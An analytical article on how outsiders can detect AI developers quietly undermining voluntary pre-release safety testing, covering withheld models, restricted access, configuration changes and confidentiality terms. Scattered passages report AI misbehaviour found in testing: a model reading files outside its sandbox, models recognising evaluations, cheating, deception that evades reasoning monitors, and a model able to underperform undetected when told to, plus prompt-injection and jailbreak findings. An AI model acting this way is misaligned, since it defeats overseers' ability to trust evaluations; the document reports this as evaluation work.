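# Detecting quiet non-cooperation by AI developers under voluntary testing regimes

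## How voluntary testing works and how cooperation can fail unnoticed

In voluntary testing, a developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) lets an outside tester examine a model, though no law requires it to. The testers are government institutes, chiefly in Britain and the United States, and a handful of private evaluators. They try to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether its protections against misuse hold up. Some also look for deceptive behaviour by the model itself. The developer decides which model to provide, for how long and with how much information, and can withdraw at any time.

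Quiet non-cooperation occurs when a developer appears to take part in a test but does something undisclosed that defeats the test's purpose. For example, a company might give testers a weaker model than the one it sells. This is hard for outsiders to detect because AI companies often change their products for ordinary reasons, and many of those changes look the same as an attempt to dodge a test.

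### From training to release

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In a second phase, called post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Throughout training, the developer saves many copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Late checkpoints can differ from one another in ways that matter to a tester, because refusals and much of the skill at long tasks come from post-training.

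To offer a model to customers, the developer combines its weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters that block some requests and answers, settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and perhaps tools such as a web browser. Routing software decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Together, these make up the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also include the hardware and serving software, because they count anything that can materially affect the behaviour under test. Two configurations with identical weights may behave differently. For example, a filter in one may block a question that the other answers in full.

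Outside testing before release usually begins when the developer has a nearly finished checkpoint and a planned launch date. The developer gives the tester an account and some information about the model, and the tester runs its tasks. Training may well continue during the tests. At launch, the developer normally publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests on it, sometimes including the outside tester's findings. The developer then keeps changing the prompt, the filters and occasionally the weights, often under the same public name. Developers never release some models to the public and use them only inside the company.

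Testers often need a version of the model that no customer will get. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, but this is very little help in estimating what a user could extract after getting around the refusals. So developers supply a safeguards-removed variant, a version with reduced refusals or filters, so that testers can measure what the model can do. They do this "frequently" for the US institute, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency to which the institute belongs.

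When a tester receives a variant with safeguards removed, the tested model (the configuration the tester was given) is meant to differ from the released model (the one that customers or internal users receive). A mismatch is therefore not evidence of bad faith until someone knows what the developer declared. To judge the protections as well, the tester needs a second configuration with every filter switched on, plus some assurance about how the two configurations relate. A variant built from an older checkpoint than the release could understate the released model's abilities even if both parties acted in good faith.

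### Who tests, and on what footing

The British tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its account of its methods, it began building its evaluation team in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI describes its security work with two leading American developers as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

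Its American counterpart, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and testing in classified environments. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

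In its two announcements, NIST did not define a "major" model, set a minimum period of access, say what a developer must disclose about later changes, or name a consequence for holding a model back. An outsider who notices that a model went untested therefore cannot point to a published term that the omission breaches.

The White House has expanded the arrangement but kept it voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. Under it, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or advance clearance. The administration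 finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed an accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. An auditor inside the company could in principle see things that a remote tester cannot. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has little force beyond that.

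CAISI has had an unsettled year. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current official name, which has a second S, although its 2026 testing agreements use the older name. Its new remit still relies on "voluntary agreements" with developers. One director lost the job within days of taking it in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

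A month later CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It still publishes some material, including a new draft on evaluation practice that NIST lists as open for comment until February 2027. But now that the reports have stopped, if CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, the developer may have withheld the model, or CAISI may have tested it thoroughly without publishing the results.

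METR, a private nonprofit evaluator best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its public list holds fifteen evaluation reports. Twelve are labelled "partnership", and the three without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can also examine a closed model without the developer's help once it is on sale, but before then it needs an invitation.

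Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that looks for signs of models deceiving their users or overseers, has likewise tested unreleased models by arrangement with their developers. Private testers depend on developers for this access, which gives them a reason to be tactful, since an evaluator that publicly complains about poor access could get less next time.

### What counts as quiet non-cooperation

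Open refusal is the easiest case to distinguish from quiet non-cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the model was Mythos 5.1 and that this was Anthropic's first pre-release evaluation to leave AISI out. The decision may have been a bad one, but it left nobody believing that AISI had tested the model.

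A test may also be missing for reasons outside the company. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that later that month the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed its block on British testing by 11 October. A developer that complied with the White House in those weeks would have left the same gap in AISI's records as one with something to hide.

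Routine engineering changes are harder to distinguish from non-cooperation, because they also break the link between a test and a product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users found it oddly flattering and eager to agree. OpenAI traced the fault to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and withdrew it within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to avoid testing. Developers also release changes to some users first, compare two versions side by side, and serve different configurations in different countries.

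The third innocent cause is human error. An engineer might give the tester the address of last month's checkpoint, or leave a filter on in a variant that should have its safeguards removed. Such mistakes spoil the test as thoroughly as deliberate interference would.

These cases differ from quiet non-cooperation in what the developer knew and whether it told the tester, neither of which can be seen in a model's outputs. A developer may also learn of a problem after the test. If the engineer discovers the wrong address a week later and the company lets the result stand, the honest error becomes quiet non-cooperation without any further change to the model. Much the same happens when a developer keeps advertising a test result that it knows a routine update has made outdated.

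The table below lists the main forms of quiet non-cooperation. The "chain of thought" in the second row is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers often hide or summarise this text.

| Form | What the developer gains | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Model not submitted.** The developer keeps one model out of testing while it submits others. | It avoids an unwelcome finding or a delayed launch, and nobody outside learns how capable its strongest system is. | A system card without outside results where earlier ones had them; signs that staff use a model no tester has mentioned. |
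| **Access narrowed.** The tester gets fewer days, lower usage limits, no chain of thought or no safeguards-removed variant. | The test finds fewer abilities and weaknesses, yet the developer can still point to a test. | Complaints or caveats in the tester's report; terms that shrink from one model to the next. |
| **Different version supplied.** The tester gets a weaker or more cautious configuration than customers do. | The public credits the released model with a result that belongs to another one. | Differences in answers, scores or speed once the tester can use the released model. |
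| **Change after the test.** The developer retrains the model, adds tools or loosens filters once the tester has finished. | It can add abilities without facing a second test. | Behaviour that departs from the tester's records although the name is unchanged; dates in release notes. |
| **Misleading answers to testers.** The developer misdescribes the checkpoint, its training or its safeguards. | It steers how the tester reads its own results. | Contradictions with later publications, internal records or the accounts of staff. |

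The forms of non-cooperation overlap. Suppose a developer gives a tester an early checkpoint, then trains it for three more weeks. If the developer told the tester about the extra training, it has hidden nothing, and the tester can add a caveat. If it called the checkpoint final while planning further training, it has both supplied a different version and given a misleading answer. Establishing what the developer said at the time seems to merit more effort than classifying the case.

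Showing that a developer gained from restricting access also doesn't prove that the gain was its motive. Restricting access hides weaknesses, but it also protects trade secrets and lowers the risk that someone steals the model. A developer can give legitimate reasons like these for almost any single restriction. The June executive order addresses these concerns by making government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

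The traces also differ in who can notice them. Any reader can see that a system card lacks a section on outside testing. The tester can see that its access has been narrowed, but may have agreed not to discuss it. If the company tests one version and releases another, nobody outside the company can compare the two before launch. Once the model is on sale, the tester can buy ordinary access and look for differences, provided that it kept good records and tested something comparable. A tester that only had a variant with safeguards removed has no records of the configuration that went on sale. Misleading answers from the company may leave no trace in the model's behaviour, in which case the evidence has to come from documents or people.

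### When a result is bound to a model

Several of these forms raise the question of what a test result is about. Ristea and Mavroudis split any finding about a model into two claims. The first is that some configuration had a certain property when tested. The second is that people who later use the model under its public name reach that same configuration. A tester can be right about the first claim even if the second is false or cannot be checked.

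Their definition uses an identifier *i*, such as a model's public name, and *r*(*i*; *c*), the configuration that the identifier reaches in circumstances *c*, for example at a given hour from a given country or type of account. The identifier is stable over a range of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A claim about the model, meant for use across *C*, is bound if the identifier is stable over *C* and leads to some configuration, and unbound otherwise.

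In an invented case, an institute tests Model X in March and finds that it refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with writing malicious software. The name "Model X" then refers to a checkpoint from 1 March behind a strict filter. In April the developer launches Model X with a checkpoint from 20 March and a looser filter, because early customers complained about needless refusals. The institute's figure is still correct for the March configuration, but a customer in May can learn very little from it, since the model now called Model X might refuse 99 of the 100 requests or 60 of them.

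Suppose instead that the developer changed nothing. The claim then meets the formal condition for being bound, because the name referred to one configuration throughout. But the institute has the same evidence as before, a name that stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis address this in their explanation of the definition, where they call a claim unbound if no procedure available to a later party reliably recovers the configuration behind it. This criterion is more useful for voluntary testing than the formal condition. For a tester's purposes, a result is bound to a configuration only if a later party can establish that the developer still serves that configuration. An honest developer can fail to meet this criterion by offering no way to check.

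Ordinary software security has long had a way to detect changes to a file. An auditor of firmware (the built-in software of a device) cites a hash, a short string computed from the file, and any alteration to the file yields a different string. Anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation. Nobody outside the company holds the weights of a closed model, so outsiders have nothing to hash. They can identify the model only by its name, which the developer can assign to a different model at any time. Ristea and Mavroudis found that even names containing a date led to shifting backend identifiers at OpenAI.

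The definition suggests judging each change against the particular finding, since a name becomes unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations relevant to a class of security claims. Two new lines in a system prompt could overturn a result about refusals but leave a result about pathogen knowledge untouched, at least if the tester measured that knowledge in a safeguards-removed variant. If every move from one type of chip to another counted as a new configuration, practically every result would become unbound within days and the term would no longer be useful. Someone still has to judge which changes are material, and at present it is usually the developer, who alone knows what changed.

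An unbound result does not count against a developer, since ordinary maintenance can produce one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a hostile version, in which a provider changes the configuration and tunes the new one to reproduce the old answers on the questions it expects a tester to ask. The provider could even say it had swapped nothing, because it still regards the new configuration as the same model. Whether the change was routine or hostile, a tester without a bound result must either repeat the whole test on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every later use of the model as possible use of a system that nobody outside the company has examined.

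## Models that are not submitted and tests that are not reported

A tester can tie a result to a specific configuration only if the developer submits a model. If the developer submits nothing, the tester has no answers to compare later, and an outsider can find only a gap in the public record. To notice that gap, the outsider needs some idea of what the record would normally contain.

### Matching releases to tests

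The searcher first lists the developer's releases, including models that only selected partners can use. For each one, the searcher reads the system card's account of external testing and what the testers themselves have published, and compares both with the record for the previous model of the same kind. For each difference, the searcher asks the developer and the tester whether the tester received the model, when, and in which configuration. If the tester didn't receive it, the searcher asks who decided that.

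Developers revise their system cards, so it is useful to save copies. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it twice that month. One correction changed the summary of alignment risk (the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low".

Anthropic's 2026 releases suit the method well because the company publishes long cards even for models that few people can use. Claude Mythos Preview went only to a limited set of partners in April, but its published card has a section on external testing. Since June the company has offered its strongest model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

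Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not go beyond what its most capable model could already do, and it took the same view of Sonnet 5 a month later. A missing outside test of either would be less worrying than a missing test of a new Mythos model. But this ranking is the developer's own, and it can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Opus 5 the company's "previous frontier". It gave Opus 5 a score of 160.7 on Anthropic's capability index, against 159.5 for Mythos 5, with margins of error too wide to show which model is more capable.

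Titles can mislead too. One March entry on METR's public list names Claude Opus 4.6, but METR was reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Another March entry concerns Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Neither entry is a test of a new model before release. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, by contrast, appear as a long quotation in Anthropic's card, so someone who searched only the testers' websites could miss them.

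For the main releases from June to September, leaving out Sonnet 5, the search gives this:

| Release | Who could use it | Outside testing on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5**, 9 June | Fable 5: general use. Mythos 5: vetted partners. | Four sections of the card on AISI's work, plus findings from METR and Andon Labs. |
| **Opus 5**, 24 July | General use. | AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. |
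| **Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1**, 1 September | Fable 5.1: general use. Mythos 5.1: vetted American organisations. | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. No AISI section in the card's contents list. |
| **Opus 5.5**, 22 September | General use. | Press reports that AISI would not get it before American officials had reviewed it. |

The four AISI sections in June covered the model's skill at cyberattack, the strength of its safeguards, its alignment, and how well overseers could monitor it through its chain of thought. AISI (2026) later reported that the institute was running security tests on Mythos 5 in July, weeks after the release.

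AISI's disappearance from the September contents list is a reason to ask why, but weak evidence of non-cooperation. The September card is about a hundred pages shorter than the June one, and it also has no section for Andon Labs, a private evaluator that had its own in June. Anthropic also mentions testers without naming them, such as a partner that caught the new model reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

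Models that a developer uses only inside the company are much harder to match, because they have no public name or launch date. Developers later disclose some of this use in model cards. Anthropic based part of its assessment of Mythos 5 on "extensive internal use" before release, so its staff were using the model before any outsider could list it.

Reviewers can also compare reporting across companies. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and checkable the reporting is and does not evaluate the models. Reviewers can take the same approach to the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, turning each promise into questions that public documents can answer and awarding points for the answers.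 Such a score measures disclosure, so a company that skipped an outside test would get the same zero as one that went through the test under a confidentiality agreement and published nothing.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access. A careful reader could have suspected that day, from the US restriction and the missing AISI section, that the institute had not received the model. But the same evidence was also consistent with AISI having tested the model and the results not yet being published.

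AISI could not easily fill the gap by using Fable 5.1, although Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. When Fable's filters flag a request as related to hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, while it describes Mythos 5.1 as the strongest cyber model it has released.

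Eight days after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations did get access, according to Kelly. An outsider could now be fairly sure that AISI had not tested the model before release. Some explanations also became less likely. AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra only the week before, as Jones reported, so it could evidently still take on new models, and American developers had not shut it out as a group. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

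At that point the evidence slightly favoured a decision by Anthropic alone. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns that people could get around their safeguards. Anthropic's remark about working with Washington suggested that officials still had some say over access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that neither side had said whether AISI would get the model later. Ruberry reported that people in Britain feared Washington would end up as the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

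On 24 September the public learned that the White House had asked to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to Stan, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. An unnamed American official called the arrangement "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

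An outsider now had a second explanation for the gap of 1 September. A policy that covered every new model would account for Mythos 5.1, and AISI's test of Astra is consistent with it, because American testers may have finished with Astra first. The dates fit less well, because AISI would have had to do its work in August for a model launched on 1 September, and the press reports do not establish that the White House had made its request by then. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

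Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) attributed AISI's lack of access to the White House's request, but the article's subheading described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined to submit a model for testing". Neither company had replied to the magazine's questions by publication.

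On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters could not immediately get comment from Trump's representatives or either company (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was careful about how long that would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

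Before the reversal, either company could withhold a model from AISI and cite Washington's request, or say nothing and let others assume that was the reason. If AISI does not test a new model after 12 October, that explanation needs new evidence. The reversal helps little in interpreting the case of Mythos 5.1, because the reports don't give the date of the original request or Anthropic's reply.

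Outsiders can't easily tell a government request from a company's own decision, partly because a request need not leave any public document. It can be made by phone, whereas a legal order would normally include a date, a scope and an official's name. In both cases the company withholds the model, the tester has nothing to publish, and everyone involved has some reason to keep quiet. The company may not want to embarrass officials whose goodwill it needs, and the officials may not want to publicize pressure on an ally. According to Stan, neither company would discuss the request with reporters in September, and the White House did not answer their questions. A company may also have both reasons for withholding a model, for instance when it welcomes a request that spares it a test.

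Some evidence would help to separate the effect of the request from the developer's own choice. A dated copy of the request would show whether it came before the developer's decision. If several developers received the same request and only one withheld its model, that developer's own choice would explain more of the gap. If a developer handed over the withheld model as soon as the request lapsed, the request would explain more. AISI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a dated list of the models it receives, if its agreements with developers allow this.

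### How reporting terms hide gaps

A tester may not answer when asked whether it examined a model. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is evaluating it and which developer it belongs to. They refer to the model by a codename. This protects companies' plans and makes leaks less likely, but it also means that most METR staff might not know that a test is under way or that METR has just lost access to a model.

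Confidentiality can bind the developer as well. While preparing the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 access to many of its internal messages and asked it whether the draft left out important concerns. The review identified two further observations that staff had grouped internally with the sandbox incident. Anthropic responded in the card that the observations came from external partners and that it could not describe them without a third party's approval. It considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. If Anthropic had kept the review private, readers probably wouldn't know that these two findings exist. They still don't know what the findings are or who made them.

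A developer with the right to approve publications can keep a result hidden even when the test itself is public knowledge. METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were entirely under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies and did not want people to think it had "audited" either model.

The terms were looser when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the published summary. The company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR considers such reviews reasonable because they let a developer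 share technical details without fearing accidental publication. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's account is good evidence about the published summary, but it doesn't help with unpublished reports, because outsiders see no report whether a company blocked one or the test never happened.

METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot study examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right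 to approve the public report that METR wrote. Because the study assessed companies at a point in time, regardless of what they were launching, it could include models that are not on any list of releases.

Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved disclosing its information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then dropped out. The public would have seen a report on three companies, with no sign that a fourth had taken part. A developer missing from the published list may therefore have refused, dropped out or never been invited.

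Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. One week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, which it said was for notice and not approval, but it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

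METR accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It acknowledges that this dependence affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In exchange, it got more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

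Letting companies withdraw silently seems reasonable for a first attempt. Without that option, one or more of them might have refused to start, and the public would have learned less. METR could make a repeat more informative by publishing how many companies started and how many finished. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might be able to work out from those numbers which one left, and a company that expected this might prefer not to start.

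## Restricted access and what it does to test results

A developer that submits its model still controls how much the tester can do with it. The developer chooses which version to submit, how many days the tester has and how many queries the tester may send. It also decides whether the tester may read the model's chain of thought, retrain the model, inspect its internals or learn how the company trained it.

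Restricted access mostly weakens reassuring results. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards in an afternoon has found a real weakness, however poor the access was. If the tester finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the tester may have run out of time. Developers face the same problem with their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

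Poor access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers with more time and context can repeat their tests and correct an overestimate.

### Time

Testers who have three weeks or less mostly rely on existing tools such as public benchmarks and shared prompts, according to Charnock and colleagues. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun the ones that failed. Short testing periods therefore first rule out conclusions that require a new experiment.

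Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo found no gross misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour. Apollo expected better experiments to take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo warns readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

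Publishing this was useful because Anthropic could not then present the engagement as a pass. A few more days might not have fixed the assessment, since nobody has a settled method for testing a model that recognises tests.

AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model, Opus 4.6, and did report findings. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI developer, and saw no instance of this. AISI added that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident of not being caught. The result supports the claim that the model did not sabotage the tasks AISI tested, but much more testing would be needed to show that it doesn't sabotage research in general.

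Developers and testers publish the length of only some tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the published periods with quotations from system cards and METR's reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so table entries that rely on the list alone are less certain than the rest, though the list's figures for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. The weekday counts in the table are approximate.

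| Model and release | Tester | Published period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5**, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| **o3 and o4-mini**, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; first checkpoint four weeks before release | 15 to 20 | miclchen |
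| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | Two outside groups, on prompt injection | Two weeks | 10 | OpenAI |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5**, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | 5 at most | miclchen |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max**, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | miclchen |
| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of attacks on the model | 5 | miclchen |
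| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | CAISI | One week for biology, one week for cyber | 5 each | Anthropic |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | Apollo | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; no end date | Unknown | Anthropic |
| **GPT-5.5**, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, June 2026 | METR | No dates in METR's summary | Unknown | METR |
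| **Claude Opus 5.5**, September 2026 | METR | Only the report's date, 22 September, in METR's public list | Unknown | METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* |

For comparison, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same minimum as often necessary for substantially novel systems.

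In the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to the 20-day standard. METR had access for 20 weekdays if its access lasted until release day, but the published dates don't show whether it did. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the standard. AEF-1 is looser than the Code on this point because its wording covers only novel systems, and a developer could argue that a model such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an update.

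The number of days of access is also a rough measure of the work done, because a tester that receives a model seven days before launch may not test it on all seven. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work on GPT-5 by over 400 outside testers, an average of about 12 hours each.

Short tests can still find real faults. The prompt-injection testers spent their two weeks on GPT-5 looking for ways to hide malicious instructions in material that ChatGPT reads, such as emails. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before the release.

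### Query limits

A tight usage limit does the most harm when the tester is looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each conversation. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no misbehaviour can't rule out rates up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

After 300 test conversations with no misbehavior, the true rate could still be 1%. After 30,000, it could still be 0.01%, and at that rate a model that handles ten million conversations a day would misbehave a thousand times a day. The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and running more queries can't guarantee that.

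Developers and their partners can test on a much larger scale than most testers. The AI red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, ran almost a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5. Anthropic used around 100,000 queries, built from about 750 starting scenarios, in its automated audit of Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that the audit was still bound to miss some very rare failures. CAISI's cyber assessment of that model used tens of millions of tokens. A tester with an ordinary customer's rate limits might not get statistically significant results at all.

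Testers with a small query allowance can learn more from each query if the developer shows them log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", a tester who can see the scores may learn this from one query. Without the scores, the tester has to repeat the request until the model begins a reply that way.

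### Model variants and chain of thought

A tester needs access to a version of the model without safeguards to draw firm conclusions about its abilities. It must also test the final safeguards before it can draw any conclusions about how well they will work in the product customers use.

A tester that can't examine the final safeguards can't confirm that the developer has fixed the flaws it found, as happened with the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI responded that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test that configuration.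 The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it had engaged for the claim that the new safeguards worked.

The chain of thought helps a tester judge whether a model with a bad score couldn't solve the problems or chose not to, which is hard to tell from the final answers alone. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. A tester without the reasoning text could still have reported GPT-5's scores, but would have had much less reason to treat them as the model's best effort.

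Reviews of a model's reasoning miss some deception. OpenAI built a monitor to detect deception in GPT-5's reasoning and tested it on an internal set of conversations. The monitor caught an estimated 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct.

The reasoning text also seems to be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had to instruct it to do this, and otherwise found it better behaved than Sol. Still, a tester who reads Astra's reasoning and finds no sign of holding back has weaker evidence than METR had with GPT-5.

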